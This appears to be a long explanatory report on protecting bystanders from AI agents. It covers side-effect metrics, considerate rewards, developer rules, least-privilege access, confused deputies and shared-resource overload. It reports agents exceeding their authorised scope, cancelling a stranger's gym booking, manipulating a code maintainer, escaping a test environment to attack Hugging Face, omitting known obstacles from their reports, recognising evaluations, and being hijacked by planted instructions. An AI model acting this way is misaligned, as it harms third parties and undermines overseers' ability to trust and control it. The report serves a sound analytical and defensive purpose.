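The most serious limitation is that the measure doesn't depend on who was entitled to the control. A burglar loses empowerment when a householder locks the door, and a bidder loses some when somebody else's agent bids higher, which is acceptable for the reasons given in the previous section. Conversely, software that reads a stranger's calendar and changes nothing leaves the stranger's empowerment unchanged. A person setting limits therefore still has to ask first whether the effect needs consent. The measure works best for comparing two versions of an agent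 on the same tasks, with the same outcomes and reference policy, because the arbitrary choices then affect both versions alike.

### Other measures of side effects

Researchers had already spent some years trying to measure an agent's unwanted side effects, mostly using the example of a robot that breaks a vase while crossing a room. Their measures can give completely different results for Priya's workshop.

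*Relative reachability*, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2019, penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach than they would be from a baseline state. A state counts as reachable if the acting agent can reach it. The colleague's assistant can cancel its bookings at any time, so it can still bring about any arrangement of the room and its penalty is zero.

*Attainable utility preservation* (Turner and colleagues, 2020) penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals. If other people might have taken the room first, holding it makes the assistant better able to pursue any goal that needs the room, so the assistant gets a penalty. However, this penalty is for the assistant's own gain in power, so it would be the same if Priya did not exist.

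*Counterfactual harm*, which Richens, Beard and Thompson developed in 2022, measures how much worse off a person is than they would have been under a default action, ignoring any gains. If Priya wanted Monday, she gets Monday and the harm is zero. If she wanted Tuesday and would pay 20 dollars to avoid the change, the harm is 20 dollars. Bystander disempowerment is 1 bit in both cases.

*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) objects that earlier side-effect methods account for only the acting agent's own future abilities. That seems a decisive objection to using the first two measures to protect bystanders. The choice between the other two depends on what the person setting limits knows. Counterfactual harm is closer to what a court would compensate, but it requires knowing what Priya wanted. Empowerment can be calculated without asking her, so it also counts options she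 would never have used.

### Putting other people into the reward

One way to make an agent that learns by maximising a reward more considerate is to include others' interests in that reward. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) was an early attempt. It simulated a robot sharing a room with a cat, where either could injure the other in a collision. The robot estimated the cat's interests by calculating how well it would fare itself in the cat's place, then averaged that with its own prospects, weighted by a "selfishness" setting.

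Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often. They also learned more slowly and did worse at surviving, because getting rid of the cat removes the only danger in the room. They did eventually learn to survive without harming it. The method assumes that the other party wants what the robot wants, which is reasonable for avoiding injury but much less reasonable for choosing a workshop day.

Alamdari and colleagues gave the idea a more general form. At every step, the agent receives α₁ times its ordinary reward. When it finishes its task and leaves the world in state s′, it also receives

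γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′)

Each V is a *value function*, which gives the total future reward somebody could expect starting from s′. P(V) is the probability that this V is the right one, and γ is the usual discount for later rewards. The sum is therefore the expected future reward of whoever comes next, and the agent doesn't need to know who they are or how many there are. The *caring coefficients* α₁ and α₂ set how much weight the agent gives to its own task and to everybody else, respectively, and it ignores either one if its coefficient is zero.

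They tested this in a grid modelled on Minecraft, where two agents each have to make a box in a factory that has only one key. In one version, both work at the same time, with α₁ fixed at 1. When α₂ is below 1/90, the first agent leaves with the key. It scores −24, and the second agent, which can't finish, scores −123. When α₂ is between 1/90 and 1, the first agent returns the key on its way out, and the scores are −25 and −33. When α₂ is above 1, the first agent waits for the second to use the key, and the scores swap to −33 and −25.

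The thresholds follow from the scores. Returning the key costs the first agent 1 point and gains the second 90, so it becomes worthwhile once 90 × α₂ exceeds 1. Letting the other go first costs 8 points and gains 8, so it becomes worthwhile only when the agent values the other's points above its own. The combined score improves from −147 to −58 at the first threshold and doesn't improve at all at the second. (The first threshold is so low partly because the researchers set the penalty for not finishing at 100.)

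The same paper offers variants for different views of what consideration requires. In one example, several agents take turns playing with a doll, and the first must decide where to leave it. If it maximises everyone's expected prospects, it leaves the doll near most of the agents, but if it maximises prospects under the worst value function, it leaves the doll where the farthest agent has the shortest walk. A third variant replaces V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the initial state, so the agent loses reward for making others worse off but gains none for making them better off. Here it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would make one of the others worse off. A designer who can tell the individuals apart can also give each one a separate coefficient, or reward the agent according to whoever ends up worst off.

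A separate coefficient can do harm if it is too large. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) retell another example, with names added, in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*. Alice has a garden on the shortest path to an exit and loses 20 points if anyone walks through it. An agent with a coefficient of 0 for Alice walks through the garden, and one with a coefficient of 1 walks around it. With a coefficient of 10, the agent spends 50 points building a fence, which protects Alice's garden but forces Bob, who also wants to reach the exit, to take the longer path too.

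The losses-only variant would be the safer starting point for most agents, since it gives them no reason to try to improve strangers' lives uninvited, as the AI Village agents did. However, the researchers acknowledge that an agent could still cause harm under this variant and then do just enough good to cancel it. The agent is also rewarded for other people's prospects only when the task ends, so one that expects a large penalty may do better by never finishing. The hardest problem is obtaining the value functions. The researchers suggest observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, and warn that an agent with the wrong value functions could make people worse off while appearing to help.

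### Choosing the weight

The same approach can use empowerment in place of value functions. The agent then chooses the action with the highest

user's benefit + λ × bystander's empowerment

where λ is the amount of user benefit the designer would give up for 1 bit of a bystander's control. Suppose the colleague's assistant has three options. Holding the room on both Tuesday and Thursday is worth 10 points to its user and leaves Priya with 1 bit. Holding only Tuesday is worth 8 and leaves her with 1.5 bits, because only her Monday and Tuesday requests now lead to the same day. Waiting until the user actually needs the room is worth 5 and leaves her with 2 bits.

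| λ | Hold both days | Hold Tuesday | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | **13** | 12.5 | 11 |
| 5 | 15 | **15.5** | 15 |
| 8 | 18 | 20 | **21** |

The assistant holds both days when λ is below 4, one day when it is between 4 and 6, and neither when it is above 6. Nothing in the mathematics says which of these is right. As Coase's argument about reciprocal harm would suggest, each choice leaves somebody worse off, and λ determines who. (Charging for bookings is another way to make the assistant count what others lose.)

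Adding up control across several bystanders can also hide one person's loss. If Priya's control falls from 2 bits to 1 while another colleague's rises from 2 to 3, the total is unchanged and the assistant receives no penalty for Priya's loss. Penalizing each person's loss separately, without crediting gains, avoids this.

Yang and colleagues tested the simplest version, which adds the user's and the bystander's empowerment with equal weight. They used 110 new layouts in which each simulated person had to pick up a key before reaching the goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander's reward rose significantly and the user's fell significantly. The method also assumes that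 the assistant knows what actions each bystander can take, an assumption that becomes less realistic as the number of bystanders grows.

The 2024 restatement by Alamdari and colleagues reports no new experiments, but its version may be easier to apply. The agent earns reward according to which tasks other people could still start after it finishes. In their example, a robot chef in a shared student kitchen should leave the surfaces clean and some milk in the fridge. A designer could probably list the tasks that people perform in a kitchen or a booking system, but could not list every later state of the world. The weight sets the most reward that the agent will give up to keep a task possible for somebody else.

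All these results come from small simulated grids. They show that a reward can make an agent more considerate and what the agent gives up as a result, but they give little guidance on choosing a weight for an agent with an email account.

### The rules developers write

Language-model agents get much of their guidance from documents in ordinary language, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company intends its models to behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) treats mistakes in carrying out a task as a source of harm. In one of its examples, the assistant harms a bystander by sharing inaccurate and damaging information about them, which then spreads on social media. Under the Model Spec, the assistant should reduce such harms by controlling side effects and staying within bounds, among other precautions.

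The document centres on a "chain of command" that decides which instructions prevail when they conflict. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the instructions come from sources including OpenAI, developers and users, and the same framework covers agents that must fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the real world. A bystander such as Priya has no obvious place in that chain. The rules protect her from side effects, but the assistant is not built to obey her when she says no.

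OpenAI's advice to developers has a similar gap. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI suggests prompting the model, which it released in November 2026, to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep working, and to check in before irreversible or destructive actions. That is sensible, but the model checks in with the user, not with other people the action might affect. It also has to know what is reversible. Cancelling a gym reservation is not fully reversible if booking again means joining the back of the queue.

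The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude deals with third parties more directly. Under it, Claude should stay within the scope of what its principals have asked and authorised, and should not harm or deceive third parties on a principal's behalf. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. The constitution also holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does on its own initiative than for what it is instructed to do. The agent that carried out the cancellation at the gym was running on Claude, and its action seems to conflict with several of these rules because it was uninstructed and harmed a third party.

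Neither document contains anything like α₂ or λ. Both leave the weighing to the model's judgment. This lets a rule cover cases its writers never imagined, but makes it hard to check whether the model applied the rule correctly.

### Whether models keep to the rules

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its intended scope. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without production safeguards, and Astra did so 0% of the time. This result alone would suggest that the problem was close to solved.

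Other results from the same month rank the same two models in the opposite order. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install, so its victims are almost by definition bystanders. The results may differ because OpenAI trained Astra against the kind of situation in its own test, but the tests also use different tasks, and a model may stay within its scope in one setting but not in another.

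AISI also found that agents took unsanctioned real-world actions in 10 of 122 evaluation runs, according to Live Science's *Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it*. In the most serious cases, an agent tried to slip harmful code into an open-source project, posed as fictitious people, and tried to manipulate the project's human maintainer into accepting the changes. These were cybersecurity tests, and the setup of some made the intended objective hard or impossible to reach, so the 8% rate is not an estimate for agents that book gym classes. But agents will often be given tasks that can't be done as asked. Andrew's request, for example, couldn't be met unless somebody ahead of him dropped out.

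On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told Live Science that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", or in how it reported its work to the user. Mint, relying on the Wall Street Journal, reported that in some tests the model carried on without asking permission, used external tools when that was unsafe, or failed to state accurately what it had and had not done.

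This is good evidence that a developer will hold back a product because of how it behaves, and that a newer model can behave worse. It is less direct evidence about bystanders, because "authorization" here appears to mean permission from the user or the developer. Staying within scope therefore protects Priya only if whoever set the scope thought about her.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. By then the company had resumed training its most capable systems after a pause, with their internet access cut off, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the release, has a section on "blocker deception". According to its summary, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models do about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more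 often leave out obstacles they know about when they report on their work.

That fault matters to bystanders because even a well-meaning user can't try to repair harm that the agent doesn't report. Andrew learned that a stranger had lost a place only because his agent told him. The card also records that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. If a model can tell a test from real use, its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence that it will behave well elsewhere.

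### Whether a considerate agent serves its user badly

An agent that keeps stopping to consider strangers may do its user's job badly. Several of the results above support this objection. The joint empowerment objective reduced the user's reward, and the less selfish robots did worse at surviving. OpenAI met a version of this problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less prone to what Jain called "model laziness", the tendency to put in less effort when a task gets hard. Mint describes a choice between making the model more persistent and keeping it from unauthorised actions. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," Jain says in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026).

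However, the trade-off can be very favourable. The first agent lost 1 point by returning the key, which spared the second a loss of 90. Much of what bystanders need from other people's agents, such as releasing a room when a meeting is cancelled, would hardly affect the user. And if the user's benefit was somebody else's place in the queue, the user loses nothing they were entitled to by giving it up.

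Users are also bystanders to everyone else's agents. Suppose a user is equally likely to be first or second to reach the key. If both agents are selfish, the user's average is (−24 − 123) / 2 = −73.5. If both return the key, it is (−25 − 33) / 2 = −29. A user who didn't know their position in advance should therefore prefer agents that return the key, which is the reasoning behind Critch's third test for boundaries.

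These answers do not justify giving everyone's interests equal weight. A negotiating agent that cared as much about the seller as about its user would have no reason to ask for a lower price, and the user would be right to stop using it. It makes more sense to forbid outright the acts that a principal has no right to perform and, in other cases, to give other people's losses a modest weight without rewarding the agent for unrequested favours. Anthropic's instruction to be considerate to the other side in a negotiation without representing it comes fairly close to this.

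The averages also show why training alone may not be enough. Whoever gets to the key first scores −24 with a selfish agent and −25 with a considerate one, whatever agent the other person has. That gap is small, but it could be large for a popular class or a scarce appointment. A user who minds can switch to a less considerate agent or give the current one different instructions. The gym's booking software could have refused to cancel a stranger's reservation no matter which agent sent the request, and that check would not have depended on Andrew, Anthropic or anyone's choice of weight.

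## Limiting what an agent can access

Security engineers have about fifty years of experience with checks like the one the gym's booking software lacked, and most of it applies to agents. The main difference is that an agent chooses its own steps, so nobody can say exactly what access it will need before it starts.

### Six steps for the deployer

Whoever sets up an agent can work through the problem in this order:

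1. List every account, tool and data store the agent can touch, including access it picks up indirectly, such as a browser in which the user is already logged in.
2. Mark everything on the list that belongs to other people or affects them.
3. Grant the least the task needs, stating which objects the agent may use, what it may do to them and for how long.
4. Give any sub-agent (an agent that the first one starts to do part of the work) narrower permissions than the agent that started it.
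5. Require a person's approval for acts that affect others and can't be undone.
6. Let every permission expire, so that someone has to decide again before the agent can continue.

Much of this is official advice. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber security agencies, recommends limiting permissions to the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed, and using credentials that expire when the job is complete. But the guidance mainly concerns the organisation that deploys the agent. Marking the permissions that affect strangers is a separate step because a company could follow the guidance carefully without checking which ones do.

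### Least privilege

The rule of least privilege goes back at least to 1975, when *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, by Saltzer and Schroeder, included it among eight design principles for shared computers. Its main purpose was to limit the damage from accidents and errors. The rule suits agents well because they can also cause damage that nobody intended, as Andrew's agent did.

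Two of the other principles are just as useful. *Fail-safe defaults* means refusing access unless a rule allows it. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a rule that wrongly refuses access gets noticed quickly because somebody complains, while one that wrongly allows access may go unnoticed in normal use. The gym's booking software may have had its flaw for years because ordinary members don't try to cancel strangers' reservations. *Complete mediation* means checking every request for every object, including requests that look routine.

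In their airline example, a reservations clerk might be able to make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the clerk can supply, while only a boarding clerk can also print the passenger list. Each clerk's permissions depend on the job, and someone at the airline has worked out what each job involves.

According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), an agent typically has the same access to all its tools whether or not the current task needs them. One reason is that no developer writes an access policy for each task. The task comes from a user's typed request, and the user may know nothing about security.

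Permission to "access email" is too broad to limit an agent much. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes which tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs one, what details go into the request, how much data comes back, and what a sub-agent receives. An agent confirming a dentist's appointment could therefore have permission to send one message to one address without being able to read the rest of the inbox.

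### Counting calendar entries

Suppose Priya's company has 200 employees, each with 15 calendar entries a week for the next 12 weeks. Her colleague Marcus wants an agent to rearrange his meetings, and the quickest way to set it up is to let it edit every calendar in the company. The agent can then change 200 × 15 × 12 = 36,000 entries, of which only 180 are in Marcus's calendar. Suppose also that Marcus created 6 of his 15 weekly entries and the other 9 are invitations from other people.

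| What the agent may change | Entries |
|---|---|
| Every calendar, next 12 weeks | 36,000 |
| Marcus's calendar, next 12 weeks | 180 |
| Marcus's calendar, next 2 weeks | 30 |
| Entries Marcus created, next 2 weeks | 12 |
| The one meeting he asked to move | 1 |

The largest cut, from 36,000 entries to 180, takes away no access Marcus was entitled to, because he had no right to edit his colleagues' calendars himself. The later cuts protect fewer people and interfere more with his work. With a two-week limit, for example, the agent can't arrange next month's budget review.

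The table also understates the agent's effect on other people. If six of those 12 entries are meetings with four colleagues each, moving them changes 24 entries in calendars the agent has no permission to edit. Invitations are supposed to work this way, and the colleagues can decline. But a colleague who has already given up another appointment for the old time may not be able to get it back, so it makes sense to require Marcus's approval before the agent moves these meetings.

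An agent's read access needs limits too. The Australian Signals Directorate lists, among its examples of overly broad permissions, a calendar bot that can see everyone's meeting data when it needs only the requesting user's. To find a time when Marcus and Priya are both free, the agent has to know when Priya is busy, but not that she is at a clinic.

### The confused deputy

The count is less reassuring if the company runs one scheduling agent for all its staff, because that agent has a legitimate reason to edit any of the 36,000 entries at some point. If Marcus asks it to free the large room on Tuesday, it could delete Priya's workshop, even though Marcus could not delete the workshop himself.

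Security engineers call a program in this position a *confused deputy*. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so it had permission to write to files there. It also wrote debugging output to any file the user named. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

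Hardy argued that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, Tymshare and the user, and no way to specify which it was using for which file. He also explained that a list of forbidden file names wouldn't work well, because somebody would have to update it whenever a sensitive file was added, and some users had a legitimate reason to write to that directory.

His remedy was the *capability*, an unforgeable token that both identifies an object and carries the permission to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user who had none for the billing records could not have passed one on. In the same way, Marcus's request to the scheduling agent would come with his own permissions, and nothing in them would allow the agent to delete Priya's workshop. (Hardy's company sold an operating system built on capabilities, so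 he had a commercial interest, but the argument doesn't depend on it.)

An agent is easier to confuse than a compiler because it takes in instructions and data as the same kind of text. It can treat a sentence in a stranger's calendar invitation as an instruction. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) measured how often planted instructions made agents misuse their permissions. Each of four language models faced 500 attacks in each of two setups. On average, 90.55% of the attacks succeeded when the agent decided what to do one step at a time, and 79.05% succeeded when it wrote a plan first.

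The researchers crafted those attacks carefully, so the rates don't apply to ordinary invitations. They also found that the more capable models tended to be easier to manipulate, because they were better at following complex instructions. They tested only four models, but the result is a reason to doubt that better models will solve the problem by themselves. Something outside the agent has to keep track of who authorized each request.

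### Passing on less than the agent has

Marcus's agent might start a sub-agent to look for free times. If it hands over its own credentials, the sub-agent can do everything the first agent can. The first agent could instead ask the calendar service for a weaker credential each time it starts a sub-agent, but this is slow, and developers in a hurry will be tempted to skip it.

Some tokens let the holder weaken them without asking anyone. Birgisson and colleagues at Google described one design, called macaroons, in 2014. It relies on HMAC, a standard function that turns a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can feasibly produce the right code without the key, or work out the key from the code. The calendar service keeps a secret key K and gives Marcus's agent a token with the code

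s₀ = HMAC(K, "edit Marcus's calendar")

To restrict the token, the agent uses the old code as the key for a new one, and then does so again:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "read only")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "expires at 17:00")

The agent gives the sub-agent the three pieces of text and s₂, but neither of the earlier codes. When the sub-agent presents these, the service repeats the calculation from K and checks that the result is s₂. It then checks that the request meets every restriction. The sub-agent can't remove any of the restrictions. To remove the time limit, for example, it would need s₁, which it can't work out from s₂. It can still add further restrictions for a sub-agent of its own.

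This gives no protection if the agent passes on s₀ or the service ignores the restrictions. Anyone who steals a token of this simple kind can use it, so it should expire soon. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends that agents be unable to change their own permissions, and that every delegation have an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom.

Saltzer and Schroeder noted that withdrawing permission while somebody is using a file may severely disrupt their work. Similarly, if an agent's access expires while it is moving a meeting, some attendees could be left with the old time and others with the new one. It makes sense to let the agent finish a change it has started but not begin another.

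### Approving each action

Asking the user before every action may offer less protection than it appears to. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, originally asked for approval by default before it ran commands or modified files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as *approval fatigue*, in which people see so many requests that they stop paying close attention to them.

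In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default on most of its subscription plans to "auto mode", in which an automatic classifier, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. One reason, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, was that users approved 97% of requests. That figure alone doesn't prove much because, as Anthropic acknowledges, most of the requests were probably harmless.

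Hyrax, a third-party blog, reports a more informative test that used 1,053 commands known to be dangerous. Human testers caught 143 of them (13.6%), while the classifier caught 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

Anthropic sells the product, so independent tests would be welcome. But the decline over a session is hard to explain except by fatigue, and even the early rate is poor. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the *plans* Claude Code proposes. Some of those rejections are surely about the plan's quality rather than its safety, but the rate suggests that people still read requests that are rare and cover something they care about.

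This favours standing permission for routine work and individual approval for the few actions that affect other people. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who works roughly this way. He uses auto mode for all the code he writes himself, but checks each action when Claude reviews a proposed code change on his behalf, because that work affects other teams.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval. The gym case supports this, since an agent that treated removing a customer as a test would probably not have classified it as needing approval.

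The person who approves an agent's action is also usually the one who benefits from it. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of *separation of privilege*, which they illustrated with a bank's safe-deposit box that opens only with two keys, could help. If Marcus's agent wants the slot that Priya has booked, the calendar could require his approval to send the request and hers to release the slot. This would work even if Marcus were inconsiderate. Priya could get approval fatigue too if every colleague's agent sent her such requests, so there would have to be few of them.

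### What narrow permissions cost in completed tasks

An agent with no permissions would be perfectly safe, but it couldn't do any useful work. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* says the field has no agreed way to evaluate least privilege, and proposes measuring wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured agents' exposure using 600 written tasks for a fictional company with six departments. Each task is labelled with which of 15 permissions it needs. An agent's exposure is the sum of the points for its permissions, with 3 for each of the riskiest, 2 for each moderately risky one and 1 for each of the least risky. An agent with all 15 has an exposure of 31.

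Limiting each agent to the permissions its department might need removed 27.9% of this exposure. Adding a classifier that predicts which permissions each task requires removed 84.4%. The difference is large because a department does many kinds of work, and any one task needs only a few of its permissions. For example, a finance agent writing a summary doesn't need permission to send email outside the company.

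However, the classifier sometimes withholds a permission the task needs. Noyan tested a small language model trained for the purpose and Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general model, on 100 tasks. In the table, "excess" is the average number of risk points granted beyond what a task needs, and "equipped" is the share of tasks that received every permission they needed.

| Setting | Small model: excess | Small model: equipped | Haiku: excess | Haiku: equipped |
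|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.42 | 73% | 0.67 | 78% |
| Recommended | 0.53 | 79% | 0.91 | 86% |
| Loose | 0.97 | 84% | 2.88 | 90% |

Granting permissions more freely brings little benefit after a certain point. Moving Haiku from the recommended setting to the loose one gives four more tasks in every hundred all the permissions they need, but triples the excess permissions. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a permission they need, and that at least 90% of the permissions it grants should be needed. Neither model met both conditions at any setting.

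One independent researcher produced these results using an invented company, and no agent carried out the tasks. If an agent lacks a permission it needs, it can ask for it, so the task need not fail. With the recommended small model, the agent would ask for approval on about 21 tasks in 100, far fewer requests than if it asked before every command. The 84.4% also includes permissions that the classifier removed by mistake. The classifier relies on a description of the task, so someone who can tamper with the description can obtain more access.

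Permission to send email outside the company, which affects outsiders most directly, was among the largest sources of remaining risk. When Noyan modelled replacing the classifier's judgment on that permission with a fixed list of allowed recipients, the share of tasks lacking a permission they needed fell from 21% to 18%, and the grants became more accurate. A broader set of rules forbidding certain combinations of permissions did much worse. With the classifier switched off, those rules removed 11.5 to 13.6% of the exposure in three departments but blocked 6 to 31% of their legitimate tasks.

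In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained agents to avoid using authority that a task doesn't need. In a study of 400 tasks, the trained agents used unneeded authority 6.99 percentage points less often and kept their earlier abilities. Tu and Tu recommend this training alongside permission checks, not as a replacement for them.

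### Limits on both sides of a request

The six steps restrict only the deployer's own agent, so the service that receives requests from agents needs limits too. Before cancelling a booking, the service must check that the request came from the account that holds it or from a gym employee authorized to cancel it, and otherwise refuse.

In the gym case, the failure was on the service's side. If the agent's message to Andrew, quoted by Tom's Hardware, was accurate, the API made no such check and so broke the rule of complete mediation.

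Part of the fault was on Andrew's side. He had given the agent broad access, and software on his computer could in principle have blocked any cancellation that wasn't his own. But if 1,000 members of a gym used agents and 95% of them installed such a block, the other 50 agents could still remove anyone from any list. A single check on the gym's server would cover all 1,000.

ASD's notice about the case advises online services to use appropriate authentication, which means verifying who is making a request. Authentication is necessary but would not have been enough, because the gym could have verified that the request came from Andrew's account and still carried it out. The gym lacked *authorisation*, a check on whether that account was allowed to cancel that particular booking.

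The service's check can't establish whether Marcus wanted to move six meetings, because he is allowed to move them, so only limits on his agent protect the 24 colleagues' entries. A company that runs its own calendar can both limit the agent and have the calendar check its requests, but in what Reid and colleagues call an open environment, a deployer has to hope that the services its agent visits check the agent's requests.

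### When laboratories' agents entered other organisations' systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to SBS's *'Literally terrifying'*, the attack happened during an internal test of the models' capabilities and began when an agent broke through the boundary of its testing environment. Hugging Face had no part in the test.

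Less is clear about the other laboratories. Business Today's *AI assistant hacks gym booking system in first known Australian autonomous cyberattack* mentions Anthropic's disclosure that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three companies. Cyber Daily's *Fitness phreak* (2026) lists Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that had disclosed autonomous attacks. The list does not include Google or give the victims or scale of the attacks. Neither mention shows whether the boundary was missing, misconfigured or overcome.

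The laboratories' cases arose in tests, so they are weak evidence of how often a scheduling agent would break into other systems. They are better evidence that withholding permission doesn't stop an agent unless something enforces the restriction. Nobody had given the agents permission to enter Hugging Face or the three companies, just as nobody had given Andrew's agent permission to cancel strangers' reservations.

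The remedy depends on how the boundary failed. If a check is missing, as at the gym, someone has to write it. To catch a misconfigured boundary, the deployer needs to test it before the agent starts, for example by confirming that a harmless request to an outside address fails. If agents can overcome a boundary, the deployer needs several independent ones, as the Australian Signals Directorate also advises, and a way to stop the agents once one boundary fails.

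Testing a boundary does not have to put a real member's reservation at risk. The gym's software company could have created two dummy members, signed in as one, and tried to cancel the other's reservation.

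## Rationing shared resources among agents

A service can check every request correctly and still fail because it receives too many legitimate ones. Suppose the gym has fixed its booking software, and each of its 1,000 members now has an agent that checks the timetable for a free place once a second. When members checked by hand, about five times a day each, the site served 5,000 page views a day, and now it has to serve 86.4 million. The gym allows members to view the timetable, so no agent has exceeded its permissions, and none has touched anyone's booking. But the site becomes slow or stops working for everybody, including anyone trying to book by hand.

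One operator acting alone can do little to reduce the load. If a single agent switches to checking once a minute, the load falls by about 0.1%, and its user loses most of the free places to members whose agents check more often. This is a simple example of Reid and colleagues' warning that interactions between agents can cause failures "that no single organisation's controls can reach".

The gym's problem is *congestion*, which ends when fewer people use the resource. An overloaded website, for example, recovers overnight. *Depletion* lasts longer because what one party takes today reduces what anyone can take later, and a depleted resource such as an overfished lake may never recover.

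### Wikimedia's servers and curl's volunteers

According to Engadget's *Wikipedia is struggling with voracious AI bot crawlers*, the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, reported in 2025 that downloads of images, videos and other media were using 50% more bandwidth than in January 2024, and that bots accounted for 65% of its most expensive traffic. The increase came mainly from crawlers, programs that download pages in bulk, in this case mostly to train AI models.

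Crawlers use more of Wikimedia's resources per page than people do. People tend to read the same popular articles, so Wikimedia keeps copies of those in data centres near its readers. Crawlers also request obscure pages, which have to come from the core data centre. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a video of his debate with Ronald Reagan, and pages loaded slowly for some of them. Wikimedia can normally handle a rush like that, but crawlers had reduced its spare capacity.

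The Wikimedia Foundation's *Quo Vadis, Crawlers?* (March 2026) reported that the foundation was blocking or slowing about a quarter of automated requests, up to billions a day, because they came from crawlers that broke its rules.

Most crawlers follow a fixed routine and are not agents in the sense used here, but a later case does involve agents. In October 2026 Wikimedia announced that agents it linked to OpenAI had sent millions of automated requests to its public interfaces and downloaded millions of pages, according to InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026). They had also run hundreds of thousands of searches on the Wikidata Query Service, which answers questions from a large database of facts. Wikimedia suspects that this contributed to a partial outage of the service in May, but presents the agents as only one possible cause.

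Agents probably still cause a small part of the total load. Human Security, a company that sells protection against bots, found that AI-driven traffic nearly tripled in 2025 while human traffic grew by about 3%. But agents carrying out tasks in a browser made up only 1.7% of the AI-driven traffic, according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*. (An agent that sends requests straight to an API, as Andrew's did, may not appear in that figure.)

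People's attention can be overloaded too. Volunteers read the security reports sent to curl, a free program that much other software uses to transfer data. In July 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that about 20% of that year's reports were worthless AI-generated text and that only about 5% described a real vulnerability. Each report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours. Sending reports was permitted, and the project encouraged it by paying rewards for good ones until the end of January 2026.

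### An experiment with a shared lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses a simulation called GovSim to test whether agents hold back when they can see a shared resource running out. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch, then the catches become public and the agents talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit, so the group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons each. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fish population collapses. Two other versions use the same arithmetic for a pasture and a river.

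One careful agent can do little to save the lake. If four agents take 15 tons each a month and the fifth takes 10, the remaining 30 tons double to 60. The group wants 70 the next month, so the lake is empty in the second month. If the fifth takes nothing, the lake is empty in the third.

Even a selfish agent does better when the group cooperates. Five agents that empty the lake at once get 20 tons each, while five that each take 10 tons a month get 120 each over the year. Yet most of the 15 language models that Piatti and colleagues tested never kept the resource going for the full 12 months. The best, GPT-4o, did so in 8 of its 15 runs (53.3%). When the researchers added a greedy newcomer to four GPT-4o agents that had had three months to settle on a norm, the share of runs in which the resource lasted fell to 33.3%, and the average agent's total catch fell from 66 to 34.8.

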